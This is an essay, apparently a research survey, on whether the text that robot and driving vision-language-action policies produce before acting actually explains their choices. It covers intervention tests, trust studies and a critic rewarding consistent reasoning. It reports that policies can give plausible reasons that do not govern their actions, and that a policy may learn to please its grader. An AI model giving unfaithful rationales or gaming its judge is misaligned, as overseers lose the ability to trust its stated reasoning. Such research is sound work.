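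However, the quality of these representations depends on the teacher. In a controlled comparison on the simulated benchmark, the policy succeeded 61.5% of the time without labels, 85.5% with labels from the best teacher, and only 54.5% with labels from another model. The weakest teacher's vectors hardly varied between segments, so the policy could match them without learning much about the behaviour. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a wrong label or revise one that events contradict.

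A separate decoder was trained, with the policy left unchanged, to test whether the vectors could be turned back into statements. Compared with the teacher's sentences, the decoded ones had an F1 of 0.69 for objects and 0.43 for verbs describing what changed. A robot that used this decoder to announce its intent would often name the wrong object or the wrong change, even if its vectors were useful for controlling the arm.

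Better labels would not show whether the policy has learned to take free mugs or red ones, because both rules can fit the same demonstrations. Even if the teacher wrote "because the box is blocking the blue mug", the policy could learn to predict that phrase from the image and still choose by colour. Training on the label teaches the policy to represent what the label describes, but the policy may not use that information to choose.

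Better performance also does not show that the labelled reasons were correct. When Zha and colleagues added Gemini's reasons to the training of a policy that also learned to describe its movements in words, average progress on five real tasks rose from 44.5% to 80.1%. Adding the same reasons to a policy that learned compressed movement codes instead lowered progress from 35.2% to 26.1%. The reasons were equally accurate in both cases, so their value in training seems to depend largely on how well they fit with the rest of what the network has to learn.

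### Text that comes before the action

A policy with an embodied chain of thought produces its text before it moves. Zha and colleagues built a version of the training text for comparison with their own labels. For the red mug, it would look roughly like this:

```
full plan          pick up the red mug, then put it in the sink
current subtask    pick up the red mug
visible objects    red mug, blue mug, box, each with its position in the image
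visual plan        five points where the gripper will be over the next second
actions            move forward 8 cm, move down 3 cm, close gripper
```

At run time, the policy generates text before it acts, but it can learn from text written after the action. In this version, Gemini labelled recorded demonstrations with subtasks and object positions, and software obtained the five points by projecting the recorded path of the hand or gripper onto the camera image. The policy therefore learns to predict how an observer would describe a demonstration like the current one.

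This format contains a plan but no reason for choosing it. "Pick up the red mug" is a true statement of intent if the robot then tries to pick up the red mug, and a listener can check that by watching. Suppose the policy adds a reason:

> The box is blocking the blue mug, so I will pick up the red mug.

For the statement to be true, the box must also be in the way, and the policy must have chosen the red mug because of it. Watching one run can confirm where the box is, but not whether it influenced the choice.

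Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, train a model to criticize its plan before acting on it. The model drives a car, and they did not test it on a robot arm. Its inputs are video from two front cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It first generates "meta-actions", which describe the next 6.4 seconds in terms of speed, turning and lane, for example accelerating and then keeping speed while going straight. It then either generates a trajectory or, usually in harder situations, continues as follows:

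first meta-actions → criticism of them → revised meta-actions → trajectory

In one of their examples, the plan to accelerate towards an intersection becomes a plan to slow down early and give way.

The training data again come from observers with access to the expert's actions. Simple rules convert the recorded path of a human driver into meta-actions. To find mistakes to train on, Peng and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own meta-actions and once with the expert's. They kept scenes where the model's own meta-actions led to a clearly inaccurate trajectory and the expert's led to a better one. A larger vision-language model then explained why the first plan was worse than the expert's and how to change it. When training on these explanations, Peng and colleagues excluded the first plan from the loss so that the driving model would not learn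 to repeat the mistake.

According to Peng and colleagues, the model's trajectories were up to 17.6% more accurate than those of a model without meta-actions, and 9% more accurate than those of a model that used meta-actions but did not revise them. They also report a safety improvement, but give it as 20.5% in the abstract and 14.7% in the introduction.

They use "counterfactual" for the question "what would happen if I followed this plan?" As in *WhatIf*, the answer is a prediction about an action, not a counterfactual explanation of a choice. The model generates the predicted consequences as text from what it learned, without running a simulation, so they can be wrong even when the revised plan is better.

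### Where the action can bypass the text

A sentence can influence an action only if there is a path from one to the other. The systems differ in whether such a path exists and in what else the action can depend on:

| System | Path from the text to the action | What can bypass the text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Wachowiak and colleagues | None, because the plan exists first | Everything |
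| Lee and colleagues | During training, through the vectors that the policy learns to form | The image and instruction also reach the action decoder directly |
| Zha and colleagues | During training, through the features that the main network learns | The action network uses those features but cannot access the text |
| Embodied chain of thought, if the action follows the text | The text is an input to the action | The image is also an input |
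| Peng and colleagues | The final meta-actions are an input to the trajectory | The video and recent motion are also inputs |

An explanation can be faithful even if it had no influence on the robot's action. For example, a sentence based on a planner's log can accurately report a decision the planner made earlier. By contrast, if the main network in *EgoLAP* generated a reason while the robot was moving, the reason and the movement would come from the same features, but neither would determine the other. The robot normally generates no text when it acts, which saves time.

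Lee and colleagues try to make their policy depend on its intent vectors. In half of the training updates, they block the direct route, so information about the image and instruction can affect the movement only through the vectors. In these updates, they also penalize the policy unless its own vectors work better than vectors from another example. In their controlled comparison, the success rate was 85.5% with the blocking and 70.0% without it. However, the direct route is always open when the robot runs. Closing it would still not guarantee that a sentence decoded from the vectors was faithful, because the vectors could carry the mug's colour to the action decoder even if the sentence mentioned only the box.

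For a policy that generates text first, the bypass is easiest to see by splitting the computation in two:

p(text, action | image) = p(text | image) × p(action | image, text)

The second factor allows the text to affect the action but doesn't require it to. If the image alone is enough to predict the action, the policy may learn to ignore the text. The action would then be the same whatever the text contained, even though the text was generated first.

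A revised plan, as in *Counterfactual VLA*, gives a researcher more to check. If an arm used the same procedure, it might generate this:

> First plan: pick up the blue mug. The arm would hit the box. Revised plan: pick up the red mug.

Suppose a robot's language model plans to reach for the blue mug, writes that the arm would hit a box, and switches to the red mug. This text explains the choice only if the arm would have hit the box, the robot would have reached for the blue mug without the revision, and the sentence about the box caused the change of plan. A simulation can test the first claim. To test the second, a researcher can have the model generate a movement from its first plan. To test the third, the researcher can replace the sentence about the box and see whether the model still switches to the red mug.

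## Why a convincing or valid explanation may miss the planner's reason

A person who asks a robot a question usually has to decide whether to believe the answer without being able to run tests like these. User studies measure which explanations people like, which ones they trust and, less often, whether an explanation helps them do something. An explanation can do well on any of these measures and still be wrong about the robot.

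### What people prefer and what they trust

Chen and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them routes on three maps with seven kinds of explanation, from none to one that combined all the factors. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Adding that a move led to the shortest route raised both ratings, while adding that it led to the most flexible route raised ratings of understanding but hardly changed those of trust.

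Preferences differed from these results: when participants chose between explanations, 48% preferred the one about flexibility and 32% preferred the bare statement of the move. The explanation about the shortest route had a smaller lead over the bare statement, at 46% to 38%. But flexibility played no part in the robot's choice in the paper's worked example, so a designer who relied on preference alone would lean towards the wrong reason.

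Participants also preferred hearing about every move (57.7%) to hearing about only the critical ones (26.3%), and they trusted the full list more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full list only looks better supported. The explanation that combined all the factors took people much less time than the full list, but it did not improve understanding, although the researchers had predicted that it would. In the paper's abstract, they nevertheless claim that understanding improved.

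Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which use their current beliefs to choose among predefined ways of reaching a goal. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. Winikoff removed people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers, which left 104 of 161 responses.

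On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 with no explanation and 3.0 with full explanations. For the drone, the medians were 3.67, 3.5 and 3.17, though elsewhere the paper swaps the two robots' figures for full explanations. Only the difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

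Here too, participants' preferences did not match their trust. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it. The contrastive explanation did not mention that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which readers who had never thought of tossing it may well have wanted to know.

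Small differences in such ratings deserve some caution. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated one of three conditions better for detail, completeness, dependability and appropriate information. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference in completeness remained significant at the usual 0.05 level.

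Studies also disagree about whether people prefer fluent text from a language model or fixed templates. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* reports a finding by LeMasurier and colleagues in *Templated vs. Generative* (2024) that people considered a language model's explanations of robot failures less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. The language model was given the robot's behaviour tree and its current state.

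*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) found the opposite in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Its 32 participants significantly preferred the language model's text to a template, and they did not prefer a human's text to the language model's. The templates often included conditions such as "not in room", which help a reader very little, so the result may depend mostly on how well the templates were written.

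### What people can do with an explanation

Sreedharan and colleagues measured participants' preferences and performance. In 19 of 20 answers, participants found it more useful to be told the missing precondition than just which action had failed. In 16 of 20 answers about costs, they preferred an explanation that included the circumstances behind a high cost to a plain list of costs. The explanations they chose averaged only 3.47 and 3.21 on a five-point scale for completeness.

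In the performance test, other participants played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. Whenever they tried an action too early, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group read which precondition was missing, while the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image an AI agent would focus on. The highlighted region always included the switch.

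| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 s | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 s | 53 |

This is better evidence of usefulness than a preference, but the participants learned a rule of the game. The rule about the switch is the same however an agent chooses its moves, so the test can't show whether anyone understood the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues also point out that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias.

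*What Would I Do If...?* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2024) came closer to testing whether people understood a robot's choices. The study placed a social robot in a university entrance hall for eight hours a day over four days. The robot scored each person in view by multiplying its confidence that it had detected the person's pose correctly by an estimate of how engaged the person was. It greeted the person with the highest score, or nobody in particular if that score was too low.

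People who came over to the robot saw a picture of its latest decision. One group received only a description of the decision. A second group also received a reason, for example that the person was looking at the robot. A third group received the description, the reason and a counterfactual statement about what the robot would have done otherwise. Participants then had to predict what the robot would do if another person, Bob, were in the scene. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

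| Group | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 30 | 0.06 |
| Reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

Love and colleagues report that giving the robot's reason helped people predict its behavior, but adding a counterfactual cancelled this benefit. They suggest that the extra sentence may have been too much to take in, or may have given a false impression of the robot's intentions. Someone who hears that the robot would have greeted Person C if C had been more engaged might conclude that the robot had wanted to greet C and settled for A.

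The finding is weaker than it sounds because a direct comparison of the averages would not be statistically significant, given groups of about 30 and individual scores that varied by about 0.9 around each average. The reported significance comes from the researchers' regression models. The study supports testing counterfactual statements before giving them to users, but it gives little reason to stop using them.

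All these studies could produce excellent results for an explanation that is false. Accuracy needs a separate check, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, could make one because they knew how their simulated search-and-rescue agents behaved. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers selected situations where both kinds of agent would make the same next move, had a language model explain the move, and checked by hand whether the explanation identified the agent's strategy. Each figure covers 20 explanations:

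| What the language model received about the agent | Correct for agents that clear rubble at once | Correct for agents that explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from a decision tree trained to imitate it | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of its past actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing beyond the current situation | 70% | 0% |

The language model tended to predict that an agent would deal with rubble immediately. Without the rules, it was often right about agents that did this and always wrong about agents that didn't. The text about the box and the mugs carries the same risk, since most people would avoid a blocked mug and a language model will probably attribute the same choice to the robot. Readers are unlikely to catch such mistakes, because Zhang and colleagues observed in their participant studies that laypeople struggle to identify false statements in the explanations.

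### What counts as the planner's reason

Someone can check an explanation of a planner's choice against the model and the log. But "why the red mug?" could be about what makes the red plan good, how the search came to return it, or whether the robot was right about the table. An explanation can be accurate on one of these and wrong on another.

The plan's merits depend only on the model. The box gives the red plan a lower cost than the blue plan, even if the planner never computed the blue plan's cost.

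How the search arrived at the red plan depends on the planner. Many planners use a heuristic, an estimate of how promising each option is, to decide what to try first. Some stop at the first valid plan, and others keep looking until their time runs out. A planner that finds two equally good plans needs a way to break the tie, such as the order of the objects' names.

Suppose the planner always finds a lowest-cost plan and breaks ties alphabetically. With the box in place, the robot takes the red mug because that plan costs 2 and the plan for the blue mug costs 4. If somebody removes the box, both plans cost 2, so the planner chooses by name. The mugs are named "red" and "blue" in the model, so the robot would switch to the blue mug. But if the engineer had named the red mug "mug1" and the blue one "mug2", the robot would still take the red mug.

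| How the planner selects | Why it returned the red plan | Choice without the box |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, then name; mugs named "red" and "blue" | It costs 2 instead of 4 | Blue mug |
| Lowest cost, then name; mugs named "mug1" (red) and "mug2" (blue) | It costs 2 instead of 4 | Red mug |
| First valid plan, trying the nearer mug first | The red mug was nearer, and nothing blocked it | Red mug |
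| Best plan found before time runs out | It had found no other plan in time | Unknown without a rerun |

"The box was in the way" correctly describes the costs in every row. In the first two rows, it is also why the planner returned the red plan, although in the second, removing the box would not have changed the choice. In the third, the planner never compared the costs, so the box played no part. Moving the box to make the robot use the blue mug next time would work in the first row but fail in the second, and the only reason for the difference is that an engineer chose different names.

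Explanation software can report a preference when the planner only broke a tie. Winikoff's method assumes that when an agent picks one of several available options, it values that option more than the others. Without the box, both mugs are available, so the method's explanation for taking the red one would include a preference for red. The planner has no such preference and chose between the mugs by their names. If the designer marks the options as an ordered list, the method instead treats the agent as taking the first available option and infers no preference.

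The robot's model may also not match the world. Suppose the vision software reports that the box is blocking the blue mug, but the box is actually behind it. The planner computes a cost of 4 for the blue plan and takes the red mug. "The box was blocking the blue mug" correctly reports what the planner relied on, but it is false. A better explanation would be that the robot's model had the box in front of the blue mug, an error that a person at the table can immediately correct. Explanations of BDI agents have an advantage because they present such information as the agent's beliefs.

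### When two causes are each enough

Now suppose there is a jar in front of the blue mug as well as the box, and the robot has to move both to reach it. Each obstacle adds two actions. If ties go to the blue mug, the choices are:

```
in front of the blue mug     red plan     blue plan     choice
box and jar                  2            6             red mug
box only                     2            4             red mug
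jar only                     2            4             red mug
nothing                      2            2             blue mug
```

Removing the box alone doesn't change the choice, and neither does removing the jar alone. An explanation that could include only things whose individual removal would have changed the outcome would leave out both obstacles, although together they are the whole reason. Miller's definition and the behaviour-tree search avoid this because they allow for causes that work in combination.

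The problem is harder for a method that returns a single reason. Sreedharan and colleagues deliberately report only one missing precondition, even when several are missing, because research on explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers. If "no box in front" and "no jar in front" were separate concepts, a user might be told about the box, move it, and then see the robot fail to pick up the mug again. It would help to tell the user that the box was one of two obstacles.

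With only the box in the way, either the costs or the names would be enough for the planner that uses the names "mug1" and "mug2" to select the red mug. The planner compares the costs first, finds a difference and doesn't compare the names. The box is therefore the actual reason, although the robot would have made the same choice without it. A counterfactual test that only removes the box would miss this, but a log of the comparison would show it. So would moving the box in front of the red mug, because the costs would then favour the blue mug.

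### Choosing one valid counterfactual among many

Most decisions have more than one valid counterfactual, so somebody has to choose which one the user hears. The greeting robot is a convenient example because its rule is so simple. Suppose it sees two people, both with scores high enough for a greeting:

```
            confidence     engagement     score
Person A    0.9            0.8            0.72
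Person B    0.8            0.6            0.48
```

The robot greets A. It would have greeted B if any one of these had been true:

- A's engagement had been below 0.53.
- The robot's confidence in its detection of A had been below 0.6.
- B's engagement had been above 0.9.

All three counterfactuals are valid, but the first suggests that the robot greeted A because A was interested, the second because the robot could see A clearly, and the third because B was not interested enough. Engagement depends on distance and gaze, so a full search would probably find more valid counterfactuals. When several explanations were available, Love and colleagues chose one at random. This avoids favouring any kind of reason, but two people who ask about the same decision may hear different reasons, each presented as if it were the only one.

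Choosing deliberately can be worse, because the person who chooses may have an interest in the answer. Suppose the robot drops and breaks the red mug, and the owner asks why it didn't take the blue one. For a lowest-cost planner, two of the earlier counterfactuals are valid: the robot would have taken the blue mug if the box had been in front of the red one, or if the engineer had set the cost of picking up the red mug above 3. The first draws attention to whoever set the table, and the second to the engineer. A manufacturer could always cherry-pick explanations of the first kind without saying anything false. Rerunning the planner would confirm each statement, so a test of validity can't detect this cherry-picking. An investigator would need the counterfactuals the manufacturer left out, or at least its rule for choosing among them.

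Giving users every answer is not practical either, since a full search can return dozens. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* suggests several filters, such as keeping only changes that lead to likely situations or variables close to the decision in the causal graph. It also suggests summarizing the list with a language model. Each method would affect which causes users see, and the language model's choices would be the hardest to predict or check. It seems sensible to fix the selection rule before anyone asks about a particular decision, and to keep the full list in the log.

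### When the merits of the plan are enough

A good reply to much of this is that most users have no interest in the planner's search. Someone deciding whether to let the robot carry on wants to know that the red mug takes two actions and the blue one four. The order in which the planner tried them would only distract. If the comparison and the facts about the table are correct, the plan's merits are enough for that decision, even if software computed them after the plan was made.

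The wording should still claim only what the software's information supports. "The red plan is shorter" requires only a correct comparison, while "I chose the red plan because it is shorter" also requires that the comparison led to the choice. The first sentence is just as useful to someone approving the plan, and it avoids a claim about the search that may be false.

Explaining the merits of a choice is not enough when the user wants to change the robot's next choice, predict what it will do in another scene, find a fault or establish who is responsible for an accident. The user who moved the box and still got the red mug needed to know about the names. An engineer investigating a poor plan may need to know that the planner ran out of time.

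Ties are the clearest case, because the merits are equal and can't explain the choice at all. A suitable answer would be:

> Both mugs would take two actions. The planner took the one that came first in its list.

This hardly matters for a single mug, but a rule for breaking ties can consistently affect many decisions. If a hospital robot broke ties by surname, it would bring Adams a drink before Young every time the two trips scored equally. Comparing the plans on any one occasion would show nothing wrong, and Young would have a legitimate interest in knowing how the search broke the tie.

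### How much credit a plausible rationale deserves

Language models are good at describing the merits of a choice, which makes it tempting to treat their descriptions as the reasons for it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues against this for human decisions, where researchers use language models to predict what people will choose and to explain why. Wang separates three claims that need different evidence. The last column applies them to the mugs:

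| Claim about the language model | Evidence it needs | Example with the mugs |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts decisions | It gets new choices right | It predicts that the robot will take the red mug, and the robot does |
| It generates rationales | People find its accounts coherent and plausible | Bystanders accept "because the box was in the way" |
| It explains decisions | Its account reflects what produced the choice, in a test that a system merely inventing reasons would fail | Its account remains correct when the box is in front of the red mug |

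A language model can succeed at the first two without the third. It might predict a choice from familiar patterns and then add a plausible reason. Wang's main example is a study in which a language model predicts how people choose between gambles and mentions causes such as loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone who knew only the choice and some textbook psychology could have given the same explanation. To show that loss aversion explains the choices, researchers would need gambles where loss aversion and a general dislike of risk lead to different choices.

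Wang therefore asks researchers to state what an explanation is supposed to identify and to rule out simpler systems that could have produced the same text. Their evidence should fit that claim, and they should credit the explanation only for the kind of decision they tested. If an explanation mentions several causes, researchers should also specify how they relate, for example whether they are alternatives or acted together. In the box and jar example, "the box or the jar" and "the box and the jar" lead to different advice about what to move.

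One objection is that it may be unfair to hold language models to a higher standard than people, who also make up reasons for their choices after the fact. Wang replies that psychologists don't take people's reports at face value either, but treat them as data whose value depends on how they were obtained. Another objection is that an explanation is good if it helps the user. Wang agrees when the purpose is to help users, but doesn't accept helpfulness as evidence of what caused a decision. This fits the distinction between a plan's merits and the reason the planner returned it.

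Wang's position paper reports no new experiments and sets no general threshold for how much evidence is enough. Its argument seems to apply at least as well to robots as to people. Ratings of preference and trust support only the second claim in the table. The test with the search-and-rescue agents is a small example of the kind Wang has in mind. The language model would have looked much better at explaining than it was if the test had included only the agents that cleared rubble at once.

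Robots should also be easier to test than people. If a planner logs the costs it compared and any tie it broke, software can check a language model's explanation against the log. A learned policy keeps no such record, so a tester has to change the scene or the policy's text and see whether the robot still chooses the red mug.

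## Testing whether a stated reason governs the robot's choice

One way to test a learned policy's stated reason is to change the stated cause in the scene, for example by removing a box the robot cited, and see whether the robot's choice changes. Another is to change the stated reasoning, for example by replacing the sentence about the box, and see whether the action changes to match.

### Taking away the box

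Suppose a robot is told to put the blue mug in the sink, or the red one if something is blocking the blue one. In 50 scenes with a box in front of the blue mug, its policy generates "The box is blocking the blue mug, so I will pick up the red mug" and then picks up the red mug. If the box is the reason, the robot should switch to the blue mug once the box is gone. The tester removes the box from each scene and reruns the policy, and the robot switches to the blue mug in 12 of the 50 scenes.

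On its own, this result might suggest that the explanation was right about a quarter of the time. But the tester then puts the box back and removes a spoon from the other end of the table, and the choice switches in 10 of the 50 scenes:

```
box removed       12 of 50     24%
spoon removed     10 of 50     20%
difference         2 of 50      4 percentage points
```

Removing the spoon is a control edit, which shows how often the choice switches when the tester removes something that should make no difference. Removing the box produces only two more switches than removing the spoon, so the stated cause accounts for little of the robot's behaviour.

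Choices can switch after a control edit because many policies sample their actions partly at random and may choose differently even in an identical scene. A policy may also react to irrelevant changes, as D'urso and colleagues found when they altered the lighting, colours and stray objects around a robot arm. The tester can separate these effects by rerunning the 50 unedited scenes. If 6 choices switched with no edit, randomness would account for about 6 of the 12 switches, the removal of any object for about 4, and the box itself for about 2.

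Fifty scenes give only a rough estimate. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the difference of 4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 20. The box might matter in as many as a fifth of the scenes, but it is very unlikely to be the reason in most of them. The totals also don't show which of the 50 explanations were right. To find out, the tester would have to run each scene many times. If the robot took the blue mug in 9 of 10 runs without the box but in only 1 of 10 without the spoon, the explanation would be right for that scene.

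Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Switches without the box | Switches without the spoon | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 46 of 50 | 3 of 50 | The box governed most of the choices |
| 41 of 50 | 40 of 50 | Almost any edit changes the choice, so the test reveals little about the box |
| 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | Something other than the box, such as colour, probably determined the choice |

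The tester also has to pick an edit that should change the choice. This instruction favours the blue mug, so removing the box should be enough. With the original goal, which either mug would satisfy, removing the box would only create a tie, so the tester would have to move the box in front of the red mug instead.

### When the edit itself misleads

The cleanest edit is to physically remove the box from the table. Physical edits like this are slow, and on a road they may be dangerous, so researchers often edit the camera image instead. An unrealistic image edit can make the box seem to matter more or less than it does. If the software leaves a grey patch where the box was, the robot may switch mugs because of the patch, and the box will seem to matter more. If the software smears the blue mug's handle, the robot may fail to recognize that mug and stay with the red one, and the box will seem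 to matter less. An equally unrealistic control edit helps with the first error but not the second.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, show how much the style of an edit can matter. They hid parts of the camera image from several VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They filled the hidden region with the background colour, painted it black or turned it into a coarse mosaic. One of the VLAs, π0.5, normally succeeded 87% of the time, and its success rate fell as follows:

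| Way of hiding the region | Success with the target object hidden | Success with the gripper hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 10% | 34% |
| Black | 41% | 80% |
| Mosaic | 57% | 74% |

A researcher who used only black masks would conclude that π0.5 hardly needs to see its gripper, whereas one who used only the background colour would think the gripper essential. Shi and colleagues point out that a black shape can preserve the outline of whatever it covers, so the policy may still be able to locate the gripper. The background colour removes more of that information. A black mask would be a poor test for the box, because a black shape in front of the blue mug still looks like an obstacle.

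### Changing the sentence about the box

The second test is possible when a policy generates text before it acts. The tester stops the policy after the text, edits the text and lets the policy continue. Different edits test different parts of the explanation:

```
original    The box is blocking the blue mug, so I will pick up the red mug.
plan        The box is blocking the blue mug, so I will pick up the blue mug.
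reason      Nothing is blocking the blue mug, so ...
control     There is a box in front of the blue mug, so ...
```

If the robot reaches for the blue mug after the "plan" edit, its stated plan influences its movements, but that would not show that the box influenced the plan. For the "reason" edit, the tester lets the policy complete the rest of the sentence and checks whether the plan switches to the blue mug. The control edit changes the wording but not the meaning, so any switches it causes come only from the disturbance of editing the text.

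An edited sentence can also be unrealistic because it contradicts the camera image. A policy trained on text and images that agree may follow the image when they conflict. If the robot still takes the red mug after the edit, the text may have had no influence, or the text and the image may each have been enough on its own to produce the choice.

The two tests can give different answers about the same explanation:

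| Removing the box changes the choice | Editing the sentence changes the choice | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The box matters, probably at least in part through the text |
| Yes | No | The box matters by a route that bypasses the text, so the stated reason is still correct |
| No | Yes | The text governs the choice, but the policy may generate the same sentence whether or not there is a box |
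| No | No | Neither the box nor the sentence seems to have determined the choice |

In the third case, the robot acts on its stated reason but would give that reason even if it didn't act on it. Editing only the text would make the explanation look better than it is.

### Why agreement between text and action is not enough

Checking whether a policy's text agrees with its action is much easier than intervening on either. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examine the limits of such checks. They tested only open-loop predictions in driving. The policy predicts a path from recorded camera images but never drives the car, so its mistakes do not change what it encounters next.

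A robot's stated reasoning is functional if it improves the action and faithful if it reflects how the policy arrived at that action, and it can be functional without being faithful.

They then distinguish two ways to assess faithfulness. Assessing mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions, as in the tests above. If someone changes the stated manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the predicted path must turn right, and the camera image must have no way to bypass the stated manoeuvre and restore the original path. Behavioural faithfulness is assessed only from recorded text and actions, by checking whether they are consistent.

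Their policy works in stages, and the ideal is a simple chain:

```
camera image → scene description → justification → manoeuvre → path
```

Foutter and colleagues check each of the four links. They also check the justification directly against the path, so that a path can't pass merely by matching a vaguely worded manoeuvre. Each check R is 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 if they aren't, and the overall score is the product:

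F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

One inconsistency therefore makes F equal to 0. Foutter and colleagues argue that F = 1 is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness, because if each stage depends only on the one before it, the path has to reflect the text. But it is not sufficient. A robot that always takes red mugs could describe the box correctly, give it as the reason for its choice, plan to pick up the red mug and then do so. It would pass all the equivalent checks, even though it would have taken the red mug if the box had not been there.

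Even the claim that consistency is necessary holds only if each stage uses words with their ordinary meaning. Suppose faulty training has taught a robot to reach for the blue mug whenever its text contains "red mug", and for the red mug whenever its text contains "blue mug". The text completely governs the choice, but the stated plan and the action never agree. The argument by Foutter and colleagues therefore depends on the words having their ordinary meaning at each stage, which their proof seems to take for granted.

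Their ideal is also stricter than explaining a choice requires. "Turn right" does not give the kerb's position, and "pick up the red mug" does not give the mug's, so a robot that moved using only the text would do badly. The text need only determine which mug the robot takes, while the image guides its hand.

### A critic that rewards consistent text

Before training anything, Foutter and colleagues checked whether better driving came with better text. They used two versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA, one trained on annotated demonstrations and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. They compared these judgements with the errors in the predicted paths.

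The version trained with reinforcement learning improved its sideways accuracy most reliably when its text was also better, but this accuracy often improved when the text was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. When the two versions' texts were alike, accuracy along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not the text matched the scene. Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the connection between text and path inconclusive. The 200 samples fall into several small groups, and a better path with unchanged text is not evidence that the text has no effect on the policy's driving, since a policy can brake for the same reason as before and still learn to brake more smoothly.

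They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to detect inconsistencies. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the training examples, some of which contained deliberate mismatches. On a sample of 100 texts, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The critic, a much smaller model than Gemini, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on 250 examples not used in training. It was weakest at judging whether the scene description matched the image and whether the justification followed from the description.

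The next step was to use the critic as a reward. A driving policy trained on about 100,000 scenes received credit for accurate paths and for text that the critic considered consistent. The researchers tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States:

| What the training rewarded | Path error | All five checks passed | Description matched the scene | Path matched the justification |
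|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further after the demonstrations | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Text similar to an expert's reasoning, as judged by a vision-language model | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Accurate paths and consistent text | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The critic made the text and the path agree more often, but the path error was about 4% larger than with the reward for accurate paths alone. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final test, so the policy may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores well.

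Foutter and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward based on swapping pieces of reasoning text, which is closer to an intervention. The policy passed all five checks only 43.9% of the time. This result doesn't show whether its text influenced its path, because the checks measure agreement. A policy could score poorly and still depend on its text more than the others do.

In their last experiment, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 German driving scenes. Each hazard should have changed both the text and the path. With the critic's reward, the path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and the text in 18.2%, but both responded, with the text accounting for the path, in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three, which is too few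 to establish that consistent text makes a policy more responsive to hazards.

The gap between the first and last figures is more informative, because in about 16 of the roughly 21 scenes where the path responded, the text did not properly account for the response. A passenger relying on the text would usually not have learned why the car was braking or steering. The experiment had no control edit, such as a harmless object in the same place, so it's unclear how often the added image material alone affected the path. Foutter and colleagues caution that none of the policies had been trained on AI-generated images.

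### How much a robot arm's movements depend on its text

For robot arms, some of the most direct evidence about embodied chain of thought comes from work on speed. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shortens the delay while a robot generates its text, which took about five seconds per step in the original system. Much of the text hardly changes from one step to the next. For example, only 8.4% of the plan changed on average. The method reuses the previous step's text and generates the different parts in parallel, which reduced the delay to 2.2 seconds in simulation. A version that acts without waiting for new text took 0.7 seconds.

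To check whether the text still mattered, they cut it short. The text has N parts, such as the plan, the current subtask and the visible objects, and the policy normally acts after all of them. They made it produce an action Aᵢ after only the first i parts and compared this with the normal action A:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Duan and colleagues define "action faithfulness" as the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions. If the normal action moves the hand 8 cm forward and 3 cm down, and the action after the plan alone moves it 5 cm forward and 1 cm down, the difference in these two directions is 3 + 2 = 5. Duan and colleagues treat a larger difference as a sign that the action depends more on the missing text.

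They calculated it over 1,000 steps on LIBERO. The faster method scored about the same as the original for most parts of the text, while the version that does not wait generally scored lower. When the policy generated no reasoning at all, the difference was notably small, meaning that its action was close to the one it chose with the full text. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because their policy started from OpenVLA, an earlier VLA that acts without generating reasons. If so, the policy may have kept much of OpenVLA's way of choosing actions and learned to generate the text in addition.

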